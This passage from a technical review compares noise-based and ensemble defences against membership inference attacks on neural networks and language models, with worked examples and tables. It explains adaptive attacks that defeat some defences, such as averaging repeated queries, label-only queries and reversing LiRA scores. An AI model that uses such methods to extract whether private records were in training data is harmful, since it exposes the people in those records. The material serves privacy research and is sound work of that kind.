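*On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020) compared Gaussian input noise with seven other measures against overfitting. The baseline networks used almost no such measures, which should have made it easy for noise to improve accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the baseline reached 92.6% accuracy, while the most accurate network trained with noise reached about 91.8%, at $\sigma=0.025$.

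That noise did reduce leakage, cutting the advantage of a loss-threshold attack (twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%) by two thirds. Random cropping did better on both leakage and accuracy, cutting the advantage by 81% and leaving the classifier's accuracy at about 92.5%. Noise matched the 81% reduction only at $\sigma=0.2$, where the classifier's accuracy fell to about 89%. Kaya and colleagues found noise useful only on simple tasks like this one.

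They also warn against treating failed attacks as evidence of privacy. They altered each image gradually until the network classified it with high confidence, and measured the size of the change. The size could still differ between training and test images even when existing attacks had failed completely. The difference disappeared as differential privacy guarantees became stronger.

A more recent test with LiRA shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) trained the same type of network on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images with different random alterations.

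| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 100% | 76.6% | 19.56% |
| No alterations, stopped early | 86% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
| Erasing random patches | 99.2% | 76.5% | 9.95% |
| Random cropping | 95.8% | 84.3% | 0.73% |
| All alterations combined | 94.9% | 89.2% | 0.18% |

The combined alterations include cropping, mirroring, erasing and a set of changes designed for CIFAR-10. They raised accuracy by nearly 13 points and almost eliminated the measured leakage. Early stopping reduced leakage just as much, but the network was 21 points less accurate. A noisy network could therefore beat the one in the first row and still be far worse than an ordinary, well-trained network.

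Erasing patches is the alteration most like Gaussian masking, since it amounts to multiplying some pixels by zero. It halved the leakage without improving accuracy. Cropping probably works better because it makes use of a fact about pictures, that a frog moved a few pixels to the left is still a frog. Adding independent noise to every pixel doesn't make use of any such fact.

The 0.18% probably understates the risk. Aerni and colleagues' undefended network was more accurate but leaked far more, and their attack identified every canary. Rahmani and colleagues, who did not use canaries, also found that copying the target's training method could make the attack up to five times stronger for one alteration, but weaker for the full combination.

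When a network is trained on altered images, an attacker can adapt by submitting altered copies of an image. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), heavy alteration during training improved test accuracy and weakened attacks that use confidence scores, but it strengthened an attack that used altered copies, because the network had learned to recognise exactly those copies of its members. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) similarly concludes from theory that the best attack on such a network uses the whole set of altered copies.

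Gaussian noise should have the same weakness. A network trained at $\kappa=1.2$ is trained on noisy copies of its members, so an attacker should do better by submitting many copies with that noise and averaging the results. Kolomyaki and colleagues' attacker submitted only the original image.

### Choosing the noise for each record

Kassa, Adi and Bouhaddi (2025), in *Optimal Noise Injection on Training Data*, calculate a separate noise vector for each training record instead of drawing it at random. The aim is to make the network less confident about members. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities $p_j$,

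$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have 0.95. The top class is the same in both cases. The method has four steps:

1. The owner trains an ordinary, undefended network $f$.
2. For each record $x$, the owner finds the smallest change $\eta$ for which the entropy of $f(x+\eta)$ reaches a chosen minimum $\tau$.
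3. The change must stay within two limits meant to preserve the predicted class. One applies to each input feature and the other to the size of the whole change.
4. The owner trains a new network on the altered records, using both the true labels and the probabilities that $f$ gives for those records.

The limit on each feature uses its Shapley value $\phi_i$, which is the average change in the prediction when that feature joins a subset of the others, averaged over all subsets with suitable weights. The rule is

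$$|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon\left(1-\beta\,\frac{\phi_i}{\max_j\phi_j}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the noise and is unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy. If $\beta=0.8$, a feature with no influence can change by up to $\varepsilon$, and the most influential one by only $0.2\varepsilon$. The total change is limited to the gap between the top two class scores divided by the length of the gradient. This ratio estimates the distance to the nearest change of class, again by treating the network as linear.

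Kassa and colleagues tested the method on Purchase100 and Texas100. Their graphs show an attack AUC approaching 0.5, and they describe the accuracy as close to that of the undefended network. They do not claim that the method improves classification. They compared it only with the undefended network and one with uniform noise, and their attack trained a neural network on a shadow model's outputs. They did not report results for LiRA, label-only attacks or canaries.

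The noise may account for little of the improvement. Distillation, which means training on another network's probabilities, is itself a defence. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, it cut the loss-threshold attack's advantage by 81% with an accuracy loss below 5%. A comparison with distillation alone would show what the optimised noise adds. The method also keeps each record's label, so a network could still learn a canary's wrong label and reveal it to an attacker who uses only the predicted class.

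Tan, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating membership inference attacks via weighted smoothing*, vary the amount of random noise between records. They argue that records close to a cluster of similar ones are more exposed, because the network becomes very confident about them. Tan and colleagues' conference slides describe how the weights work. The owner computes a modified entropy $m_i$ for each record, which is low when the network is confident in the right label, and sets the noise weight to

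$$w_i=1-\frac{m_i-\bar m}{s},$$

where $\bar m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for the record's class. A record with average entropy gets a weight of 1, and one that is a standard deviation below average gets 2.

This weighting seems backwards for the most exposed records. Aerni and colleagues found that those are odd images that are hard for a network to fit, so many of them would receive less noise than a clear picture of a truck. The weights suit a defence against an attack that applies one confidence threshold to every record, because such an attack flags the records with the highest confidence first.

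The tests covered six datasets, including face photographs and skin images, and the attacks included "Carlini's attack", presumably LiRA. In the examples shown, weighted smoothing lost less accuracy than DP-SGD for the same measured protection. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could not stop the attacks completely without reducing accuracy, and that more noise did not always give more privacy.

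*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It uses LiRA to find vulnerable records, gives them less weight in training, and adds the same noise to all gradients. On CIFAR-10, the measured risk fell about tenfold and accuracy was preserved. The choice of records fits Aerni and colleagues' findings better, but canaries would be a useful independent check, because the defence relies on LiRA to choose which records to protect.

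### Noise in the parameters

In stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the owner adds noise to the parameters at each training step instead of to the inputs:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\nabla L(\theta_t)+\mathcal N(0,\epsilon_tI).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, including a penalty on large parameters, and $\epsilon_t$ is the step size. Ordinary training searches for a single best setting of the parameters. With this noise, the parameters eventually move among many settings that fit the data reasonably well, and the finished network is approximately a random draw from those settings. The update resembles DP-SGD, but the owner does not clip each record's gradient or choose the noise to meet a privacy target.

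Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, prove a limit on leakage, which they define as the rise in an attacker's estimated probability of membership above the share of members among the candidates. The main term of the limit is

$$\frac{B}{4}\left(e^{2B}-1\right),$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss on any record. If half the candidates are members, leakage cannot exceed 0.5 anyway. The formula falls below 0.5 only when $B$ is less than about 0.68, which requires the network to give the correct class a probability of at least 50% for every possible record. Real networks make confident mistakes, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing in practice.

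One experiment used 400 credit applications for training and 300 for testing. The other used about 40,000 training patches from breast-tissue images, without random alterations. The attack applied a single threshold to the loss. For the rows showing averages, Wu and colleagues combined the outputs of three networks saved at the end of one training run.

| Training | Credit: attack AUC | Credit: test accuracy | Tissue: attack AUC | Tissue: test accuracy |
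|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.677 | 73.4% | 0.669 | 82.3% |
| Ordinary, average of three | 0.677 | 72.0% | 0.665 | 83.7% |
| Dropout | 0.527 | 74.7% | 0.662 | 81.8% |
| Langevin noise | 0.536 | 73.6% | 0.641 | 81.7% |
| Langevin noise, average of three | 0.536 | 75.1% | 0.643 | 82.5% |

On the credit data, the single noisy network was 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one, a difference of less than one application. Dropout gave lower leakage and higher accuracy than the single noisy network, so most of the improvement over ordinary training does not require Langevin noise. The ordinary network had fitted its training data perfectly, which makes it a weak baseline.

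On the tissue images, Langevin noise lowered leakage slightly more than dropout did, but accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Averaging three noisy networks raised accuracy to 82.5%, just above the single ordinary network's 82.3%, and the attack AUC stayed lower. The average of three ordinary networks reached 83.7%, so the noise still lowered ensemble accuracy by 1.2 points.

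## Noise added to a single network's outputs

An owner can add noise to the probabilities a trained network returns without retraining it. This takes little computation and doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the most probable class stays the same. The protection depends on how often an attacker can repeat a query and on how much the predicted class alone reveals about membership.

### MemGuard and HAMP

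In *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019), the owner trains a classifier $g$ to stand in for the attacker's. It takes the network's vector of probabilities $s$ for a record and estimates the chance that the record is a member of the training set. For each query, the owner searches for the smallest change $r$ that brings $g(s+r)$ to 0.5 without changing the predicted class. The target is 0.5 because, if the noise made $g$ wrong every time, an attacker who knew about it could reverse every guess.

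The owner also limits the average size of the change, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. If $r$ has size 0.8 and the limit is 0.4, the owner can add $r$ at most half the time.

MemGuard is now mainly of historical interest, because its noise fools one specific classifier and an attacker can use another. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2023) ran nine attacks on five datasets and reported the most successful one in each case. MemGuard lowered the average TPR at 0.1% FPR only from 13.5% to 6.7%. Aerni and colleagues left it out of their tests because earlier work had already circumvented it.

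Chen and Pattabiraman's own defence, HAMP, replaces the values of the network's probabilities but keeps their order. For each query, the owner also runs the network on an input made of random values, which usually produces low and fairly even probabilities. The owner then gives the largest of these new probabilities to the class that originally came first, the next largest to the class that came second, and so on. In their example, the original probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 and the random input's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the user receives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The user gets the same predicted class but can no longer tell how certain the prediction was.

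HAMP also retrains the network with labels that give the correct class much less than 100%, and with a penalty on confident predictions. Chen and Pattabiraman tested the parts separately on the shopping records of Purchase100:

| | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.85% | 14.37% |
| Random probabilities only | 80.85% | 8.51% |
| Changed training only | 81.15% | 1.86% |
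| Both | 81.15% | 0.40% |

Replacing the output probabilities with those for a random input, without retraining, left more than half of the leakage. The remaining leakage must come from the predicted class and the order of the other classes. Retraining accounted for most of the reduction in leakage, and it also explains the small gain in accuracy over the undefended network. That gain is weak evidence in favour of HAMP, because ordinary label smoothing, which softens the labels only slightly, reached 85.6% accuracy on the same data. On the other four datasets, HAMP was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network.

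### How DynaNoise chooses the noise

Forough and Haddadi (2026), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, add more noise to confident predictions, on the assumption that these reveal the most about members. Their defence, DynaNoise, needs no retraining. It works on the logits $z_i$, the scores that a network computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

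$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For each query, the owner takes four steps:

1. The owner computes the entropy $H$ of the probabilities and converts it into a score $R=1-H/\log k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. $R$ is 0 if all classes are equally likely and close to 1 if the network is nearly certain.
2. The owner sets the noise variance to $\sigma^2=\sigma_0^2(1+\lambda R)$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is a base level and $\lambda$ controls how much extra noise confident predictions receive.
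3. The owner draws Gaussian noise with this variance separately for each class and adds it to the logits.
4. The owner divides the noisy logits by a temperature $T>1$, which smooths the prediction by bringing the classes closer together, and applies softmax again so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented three-class example, the logits are 4, 1 and 0, and the owner chooses $\sigma_0^2=0.4$, $\lambda=2$ and $T=2$. The entropy is 0.274 and $\log 3$ is 1.099, so $R=0.75$ and $\sigma^2=0.4\times(1+1.5)=1$.

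| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Original probabilities | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Random noise | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Noisy logits | 3.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Divided by $T=2$ | 1.70 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Returned probabilities | 0.644 | 0.249 | 0.107 |

Most of the drop in class A's probability from 0.936 to 0.644 comes from the smoothing. Dividing the logits by 2 without adding any noise would lower the probability to 0.736.

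Unlike MemGuard and HAMP, DynaNoise can change the predicted class, and in this example it would do so about 2% of the time. An uncertain prediction gets less noise but is easier to overturn. With logits of 1, 0.8 and 0, the noise variance is 0.45, and class B overtakes class A about 42% of the time. These changes should reduce accuracy only slightly, since B was almost as likely as A to be correct.

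### Accuracy and attack success

Forough and Haddadi tested DynaNoise on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and SST-2 (sentences labelled positive or negative). They used AlexNet for the images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for the text. Each cell in the table gives the figure without a defence, then with DynaNoise. The attack rows show the percentage of membership guesses that were correct, where random guessing gives 50%.

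| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.8% → 78.1% | 79.6% → 79.6% | 86.4% → 86.1% |
| Confidence threshold | 61.2% → 50.1% | 58.2% → 53.2% | 51.6% → 50.0% |
| Loss threshold | 61.8% → 52.2% | 60.0% → 59.4% | 53.4% → 50.1% |
| Shadow model and a trained classifier | 63.9% → 50.5% | 58.2% → 55.5% | 55.7% → 50.0% |
| LiRA | 61.0% → 53.4% | 57.2% → 56.0% | 53.6% → 50.2% |
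| Entropy | 61.3% → 50.2% | 53.6% → 51.4% | 55.6% → 50.0% |
| Entropy, using the true label | 63.9% → 50.5% | 58.6% → 55.4% | 56.7% → 50.0% |

DynaNoise changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset and did not meaningfully improve it on any. The 0.04-point gain over the undefended network on ImageNet-10 was due to chance, because random noise adds no information about the correct class. In the same study, HAMP's retraining had larger effects, raising accuracy on SST-2 to 89.0% and lowering it on ImageNet-10 to 65.9%.

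The privacy results look impressive on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, but the attackers did not adapt to the defence. The confidence attack flags a record if its highest probability exceeds 0.9. In the invented example, it would flag the original 0.936 but not the 0.736 that smoothing produces without any noise. Smoothing hides nothing from an attacker who knows $T$, since

$$T\log\frac{\hat p_A}{\hat p_B}$$

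gives back the difference between the two noisy logits, where $\hat p$ stands for the returned probabilities. For the values in the table it gives $2\times\log(0.644/0.249)=1.9$, which is 3.4 minus 1.5. An attacker who doesn't know $T$ could simply lower the threshold.

Forough and Haddadi's tests of each setting fit this explanation. Changing $\sigma_0^2$ or $\lambda$ affected the attacks only slightly, while raising the temperature affected them more. On SST-2, four of the six attacks had an accuracy of exactly 50.00%, most likely because they classified every record the same way. Much of the measured protection therefore probably arises because the attacks were designed for probabilities on a different scale.

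The version of LiRA in this study was also weak. The attacker used three shadow models without DynaNoise and fitted two Gaussians to the pooled losses of all records, whereas standard LiRA fits two for each record. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, this weaker version did slightly worse than a plain loss threshold. Forough and Haddadi report neither TPR at a low FPR nor results on canaries, so the study gives little information about the most exposed records.

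### One score for privacy and accuracy

To rank defences, Forough and Haddadi propose a score called MIDPUT. It is the average fall in attack success minus the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{MIDPUT}=\frac1n\sum_{A}\big(s_A-s'_A\big)-\big(a-a'\big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s'_A$ are the success rates of attack $A$ without and with the defence, $n$ is the number of attacks, and $a$ and $a'$ are the test accuracies without and with the defence. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell by 11.0 points on average and test accuracy fell by 0.7, so DynaNoise scores 0.103, the highest of the six defences in the study. It also scored highest on ImageNet-10, with 0.025, and came second on SST-2, with 0.041, behind HAMP's 0.071.

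An attacker needs only one attack that works, and an average over attacks doesn't show which ones still do. On ImageNet-10, the loss-threshold attack was the best both before and after the defence, and its success fell only from 60.0% to 59.4%. The score of 0.025 comes mostly from weaker attacks, which an attacker would have little reason to choose.

The highest score a defence can reach without changing accuracy also depends on how much the undefended network leaks. A defence that reduced every attack to random guessing would score 0.122 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.044 on SST-2 if accuracy stayed the same. HAMP exceeded that limit on SST-2 because retraining raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and the formula weights accuracy and attack success equally, point for point.

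MIDPUT also averages over people, as attack AUC does. If a defence let an attacker identify 1% of members with certainty but hid everyone else and left accuracy unchanged, the best attack would be right only 50.5% of the time. The defence would score about 0.117 on CIFAR-10 and rank above DynaNoise. Forough and Haddadi warn that the overall score is not a worst-case guarantee and advise readers to rely mainly on the results of individual attacks.

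HAMP's published CIFAR-10 score of 0.067 also appears to be wrong, because the accuracies and attack rates in the same study give 0.077. Correcting it would move HAMP from third place to second, ahead of SELENA.

### Averaging repeated answers

If the owner draws new noise for every query, an attacker can submit the same record $m$ times and average the answers. The noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$, so 100 queries reduce it to a tenth of $\sigma$. Against DynaNoise, the attacker would first convert each answer back into a difference between logits, as above, because the noise averages to zero in those differences.

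Suppose that class A's logit exceeds class B's by 3 if the record is a member and by 2 if it is not, and that the attacker knows both values. With $\sigma=1$ on each logit, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.41. One answer gives $\mu=1/1.41=0.71$, which limits the attacker to a TPR of 0.9% at 0.1% FPR. After 100 answers, $\mu$ is 7.1 and the attacker identifies practically every such member. A real attacker would have to estimate the two values with shadow models, which makes the attack less precise, but after that many answers the added noise would give little protection.

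Forough and Haddadi acknowledge this weakness and assume that users seldom repeat a query. They suggest storing each answer, so that a repeated query gets the same noise, or adding more noise as the number of queries grows. Storing answers by exact match would not be enough, because an attacker could change one pixel each time, receive fresh noise, and average the answers for images that the network treats almost identically. The owner would therefore have to recognise similar queries, which Forough and Haddadi also suggest.

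HAMP has been listed among the defences that repeated queries weaken, but its output step should resist them better than DynaNoise does, because HAMP's random values do not depend on the record. An attacker who averages many answers gets a typical set of low probabilities in the original order of the classes, and the first answer already revealed that order.

### Attacks that use only the predicted class

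MemGuard and the random probabilities in HAMP never change the predicted class, so they do not weaken label-only attacks, which ignore the probabilities. The same is true of Rezaei and colleagues' rule for ensembles. DynaNoise changes a few predicted classes at random, but repeating the query would show which class it usually predicts. Forough and Haddadi state that DynaNoise does not defend against label-only attacks.

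Aerni and colleagues exploited this weakness when they re-tested HAMP on CIFAR-10. They obtained the 2.1% figure for ordinary images with standard LiRA. They then submitted 18 altered copies of each image, mirrored or shifted by a few pixels, and recorded only whether the network classified each copy correctly. For every image, they used shadow models to train a small classifier that predicts membership from these 18 results. This attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA.

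Aerni and colleagues' figure of 28.5% for canaries came from the label-only attack, and is over ten percentage points higher than LiRA's. The random probabilities still gave some protection, since LiRA found more than twice as many canaries when they gave it the retrained network's real probabilities. They suspect that a label-only attack using more computation could close this gap.

HAMP's retraining offers some defence against label-only attacks. Chen and Pattabiraman found that it lowered accuracy on altered copies of members from 64.4% to 55.1% and left accuracy on altered non-members at about 46%, so the gap that the attacker exploits shrank from 18 points to 9. Their evaluation included two label-only attacks but measured success over whole datasets, which is probably why they missed the risk to unusual images.

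An earlier test of HAMP used an attacker who plants wrongly labelled copies of the target records in the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 52.4% of the targeted members of an undefended network, but only 0.34% with HAMP. The target records kept their correct labels in that test, whereas the record under attack in Aerni and colleagues' test had the wrong label, so the predicted class can reveal that the network was trained on it.

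### Noise scaled to one training record

Output noise can provide differential privacy, but only if the owner scales it to the effect of one training record. Let $f_D(x)$ be the output for input $x$ from a network trained on dataset $D$. The relevant sensitivity is the largest possible value of

$$\lVert f_D(x)-f_{D'}(x)\rVert$$

for any input and any two datasets that differ in one record. For a deep network, there is usually no useful bound on this effect smaller than the whole range of the output, so the safe amount of noise tends to obscure the prediction.

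DynaNoise scales its noise using entropy, which Forough and Haddadi describe as a practical substitute for sensitivity. They support this by comparing entropy with how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Removing a training record is a different kind of change, because it alters the network's parameters. Even for changes in the input, the evidence is mixed. Lower entropy was associated with larger output changes on the two image datasets (correlations of −0.41 and −0.46), but with slightly smaller ones on SST-2 (+0.20).

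The amount of noise in DynaNoise can also leak information, because it depends on the network's confidence, which depends on the training data. An attacker who repeats a query can measure how much the answers vary and estimate the confidence from that variation alone. A differentially private method either sets the noise without using the private data or accounts for what the choice of noise reveals.

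A study of CLIP shows that a stated $\varepsilon$ can be misleading. CLIP models convert images and text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when an image matches a description. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries to discover whether the training data included photographs of a named person. The attack starts from a random image and adjusts it 1,000 times to make its embedding match that of the name. It does this 100 times. For people whose photographs were in the training data, the resulting embeddings match the name more closely and vary less, so the attacker compares both measurements with those for meaningless strings of characters.

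The attacker also had one real photograph of each person and compared it with the generated images without submitting it to CLIP. The tests used 100 members and 100 non-members. As a defence, Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings, with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1 and $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$.

| Photographs of each member in the training data | Attack accuracy without noise | Attack accuracy with noise |
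|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 87.4% |
| 75 | 95.6% | 86.0% |

If the whole attack had been subject to $\varepsilon=1$ for each training record, the attacker could have been right at most $e/(1+e)$, or 73%, of the time about people with one photograph. The measured 87.4% is well above that. (The guarantee for people with 75 photographs would be much weaker.)

Cheng and colleagues say they calibrated the noise for each query, but they give neither its standard deviation nor a bound on how far one training record can move an embedding. If an embedding always has length 1, one record could in principle move it by 2, by reversing its direction. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, $\mu$ is about 0.27, so every number in the embedding would need noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5. In the 512-number embeddings of the audio models they also tested, the noise would have a total length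 of about 170, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. Noise that large would make a single answer useless to an honest user and almost useless to an attacker.

Even if the noise were calibrated correctly for one query, the privacy guarantee would not cover this attack. If each of the 100,000 adjustments counts as a query with fresh noise, the total privacy loss is $0.27\times\sqrt{100{,}000}\approx85$, which puts no practical limit on what the attacker can learn. The 87.4% figure is therefore evidence against this use of noise, but only weak evidence about differential privacy at $\varepsilon=1$.

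The attack also needs gradients, which an attacker would normally compute from a copy of the model's parameters. Output noise cannot protect a model if the attacker already has such a copy.

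## Tests that use noise and an ensemble together

Comparing the undefended network, noise alone, the ensemble alone, and both together shows whether the noise or the ensemble accounts for the protection. Few studies report all four results. Rezaei and colleagues attacked ensembles of DP-SGD networks but show the accuracies only on a graph. Each experiment below allows at least part of the comparison.

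### Bagging before and after the noise

The random samples in bagging already provide some randomness before the owner adds noise. Liu, Jia and Gong (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging*, study the differential privacy that this randomness gives on its own. The basic reason is simple: a record cannot influence the ensemble if no model draws it. If the models together make $m$ random draws from $n$ records, the chance that at least one draw picks a given record is

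$$p=1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^m.$$

If no draw picks the record, the ensemble behaves exactly as if the record were not in the data. Therefore

$$\text{TPR}\le(1-p)\,\text{FPR}+p.$$

For ten models that each draw 50 of 50,000 records, $p$ is about 1%, and an attacker with an FPR of 0.1% can identify at most 1.1% of members. But a network learns little from 50 images. In ordinary bagging, each model makes as many draws as there are records, so $p$ is 99.995% for ten models and the bound would allow an attacker to identify almost every member. This is consistent with the leakage that Rezaei and colleagues measured from bagged networks without noise.

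Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019) add noise to a related design in *Differentially Private Bagging*. Ordinary sample-and-aggregate, the method underlying PATE, splits the data once into $n$ disjoint parts. Jordon and colleagues repeat the random split $k$ times and train a model on every part, so each record influences $k$ of the $kn$ models. The Laplace noise on the vote counts must then be $k$ times as large, but there are also $k$ times as many votes.

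For example, noise of scale 20 reverses a lead of 130 votes among 250 models 0.32% of the time. With four splits there are 1,000 models, so the same proportional lead is 520 votes. The noise scale also rises to 80, so the chance of a reversal is still 0.32%. Repeating the split therefore does not make the noise less harmful, but it does make the result depend less on how any one split divided the records.

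The second change is to the privacy accounting. Suppose that $k=4$ and there are two classes. If all four models trained on a record vote for the same class, removing the record could change a class's vote count by four. If they split three to one, removing it could change the count by at most three. The owner saves privacy budget on a query only if, for every record, the models trained on it disagree. PATE's accounting instead saves budget when the teachers agree.

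Jordon and colleagues gave the accuracies below in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers. The models were boosted decision trees on a difficult two-class task, and no version had an AUC above 0.65.

| Method | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, worst-case accounting | 57.6% | 59.8% | 61.1% |
| Repeated splits, worst-case accounting | 57.9% | 60.6% | 61.9% |
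| Repeated splits, accounting that uses the votes | 59.1% | 61.7% | 62.4% |

At $\varepsilon=1$, the larger ensemble added 0.2 percentage points and the accounting added 1.3. At $\varepsilon=5$, the larger ensemble added 0.8 and the accounting added 0.5. Jordon and colleagues chose the best $n$ and $k$ for each figure, and the single-split method has no $k$ to tune, so the 0.2-point gain at $\varepsilon=1$ may come from the choice of settings.

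A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) objected that the main comparison was with a method from 2007 instead of PATE. Jordon and colleagues replied that PATE's accounting could be applied on top of their method, and that it almost never reduced the privacy loss on their data. The second claim is plausible for a task on which models often disagree. On an easy task such as MNIST, PATE's accounting would probably reduce the privacy loss a great deal, while theirs would reduce it very little.

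The comparison is a clean test of accuracy because it holds the formal guarantee fixed. However, it includes no undefended model and no membership attack. It is also weak evidence about deep networks, for which training compute would matter much more. The example in the published code has 100 parts and 50 splits, which would require training 5,000 models.

### Noisy layers against adversarial examples

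Liang and Samavi's *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) is closer to the idea of an ensemble of noisy neural networks. Its defence is meant to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a network misclassify them. The defence uses noisy layers for robustness and an ensemble to recover accuracy.

A robustness experiment can show whether combining noisy networks restores the accuracy lost to the noise, but not whether the ensemble protects its training records from membership inference. Robustness concerns how a trained network responds to two similar inputs, while membership inference concerns how the network would differ if one record had been left out of training.

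A network can be stable under small changes to its input and still reveal which examples it was trained on. For example, it may have memorised a picture's wrong label and return that label for every slightly altered copy. Greater stability could even help an attacker who sees only the predicted labels. To measure privacy, a tester would have to train the whole ensemble with and without canaries and attack its combined output.

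### A judge that rewrites a language model's answer

Ensemble Privacy Defense, or EPD, uses an ensemble to protect a language model and tests added noise separately. Fu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks*, build it from three models:

1. The target model has learned from the private data. In the main test it is Llama-2-7B, an older open language model, after further training on question-and-answer pairs from a dataset called TriviaQA.
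2. The base model is Llama-2-7B without that further training.
3. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, receives the question, both answers and the average loss of each answer. Its prompt asks for a new answer that stays accurate, uses general language and avoids exact quotations.

The judge mixed the two answers about 70% of the time, mostly followed the target's answer 20% of the time, and mostly followed the base model's 10% of the time. Fu and colleagues also tested a target that looks up documents in a collection instead of learning from them. In that test, the attacker tries to find out whether a document is in the collection.

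On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, EPD's answers matched the reference answer exactly 33.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for a defence that only added noise to the target's logits and 35.6% for what is apparently the undefended target. Fu and colleagues label the 35.6% row "Ground Truth", but the reference answers would match themselves every time. If the row is the undefended target, EPD lowered exact-match accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and noise alone by 8.7.

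The ensemble also did better than noise alone against a loss-threshold attack. The attack's AUC was 0.76 without a defence, 0.67 with noisy logits and 0.60 with EPD. The noise figure may be unreliable, because several of the results for noisy logits match those for HAMP to three decimal places, and one set may be a copying error.

To test both measures together, Fu and colleagues added noise to EPD. For each query they calculate a strength

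$$\beta=0.6\,(1-s)+0.4\,\frac{|L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{base}}|}{\max(L_{\text{target}},L_{\text{base}})},$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the two models' answers and $L$ is each answer's loss. If $\beta$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, they add Gaussian noise to the logits for words that occur in both the target's answer and the judge's. The noise grows with $\beta$ and shrinks for words the model is confident about.

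For example, if the two answers have a similarity of 0.9 and losses of 0.5 and 0.8, then $\beta=0.21$, and EPD adds noise at both tested thresholds. If the losses were equal, $\beta$ would be 0.06, and EPD would add noise only at the lower threshold.

Each cell gives the AUC of one of six attacks. Three use the loss: a plain threshold, a version that adjusts for how compressible the text is (Zlib), and LiRA with a reference model. Recall compares the likelihood of a text with and without other text in front of it. Min-K uses only the least likely words, and Min-K++ first puts those words' scores on a common scale.

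| Attack | No defence | EPD | EPD with noise, $\tau=0.1$ | EPD with noise, $\tau=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Loss threshold | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Zlib | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Min-K++ | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Adding noise to the ensemble reduced the AUC of only one attack, LiRA, by 0.01. Min-K and Min-K++ became somewhat stronger. At a 1% false-positive rate with the lower threshold, the share of members identified fell from 3% to 2% for Recall and the loss threshold, but rose from 3% to 5% for Min-K.

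Most of these changes are too small to interpret. The published success rates are consistent with a test on 193 members and 193 non-members, which would give an AUC near 0.6 a standard error of about 0.03. Fu and colleagues conclude that the ensemble provides most of the protection and that noise is optional. Their results support an even less favourable view of noise. They don't report how the noise affected the accuracy of the answers.

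The ensemble's own protection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can reverse the LiRA scores. LiRA's AUC falls from 0.45 without the defence to 0.23 with it, which Fu and colleagues count as one of EPD's largest improvements. But an AUC of 0.23 means that members usually score below non-members. An attacker who tests the method on a few known members would notice this and reverse the scores, which gives an AUC of 0.77. Reversing the undefended result gives only 0.55. If scores can be reversed, the strongest attack has an AUC of 0.78 without the defence and 0.77 with it.

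It's also unclear how much of the remaining benefit comes from combining models. The judge is told to generalise and avoid quotations, which could hide memorised wording even if the judge received only the target's answer. A test without the base model would separate the two effects, but Fu and colleagues don't report one.

The paper states a formal privacy guarantee for the noise, but in its formula the privacy loss grows with the noise variance. For Gaussian noise, the loss should fall as the variance rises. The loss also depends on a sensitivity that the paper never bounds. The noise is therefore better treated as an empirical defence.

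### Noise on the combining weights or on the predictions

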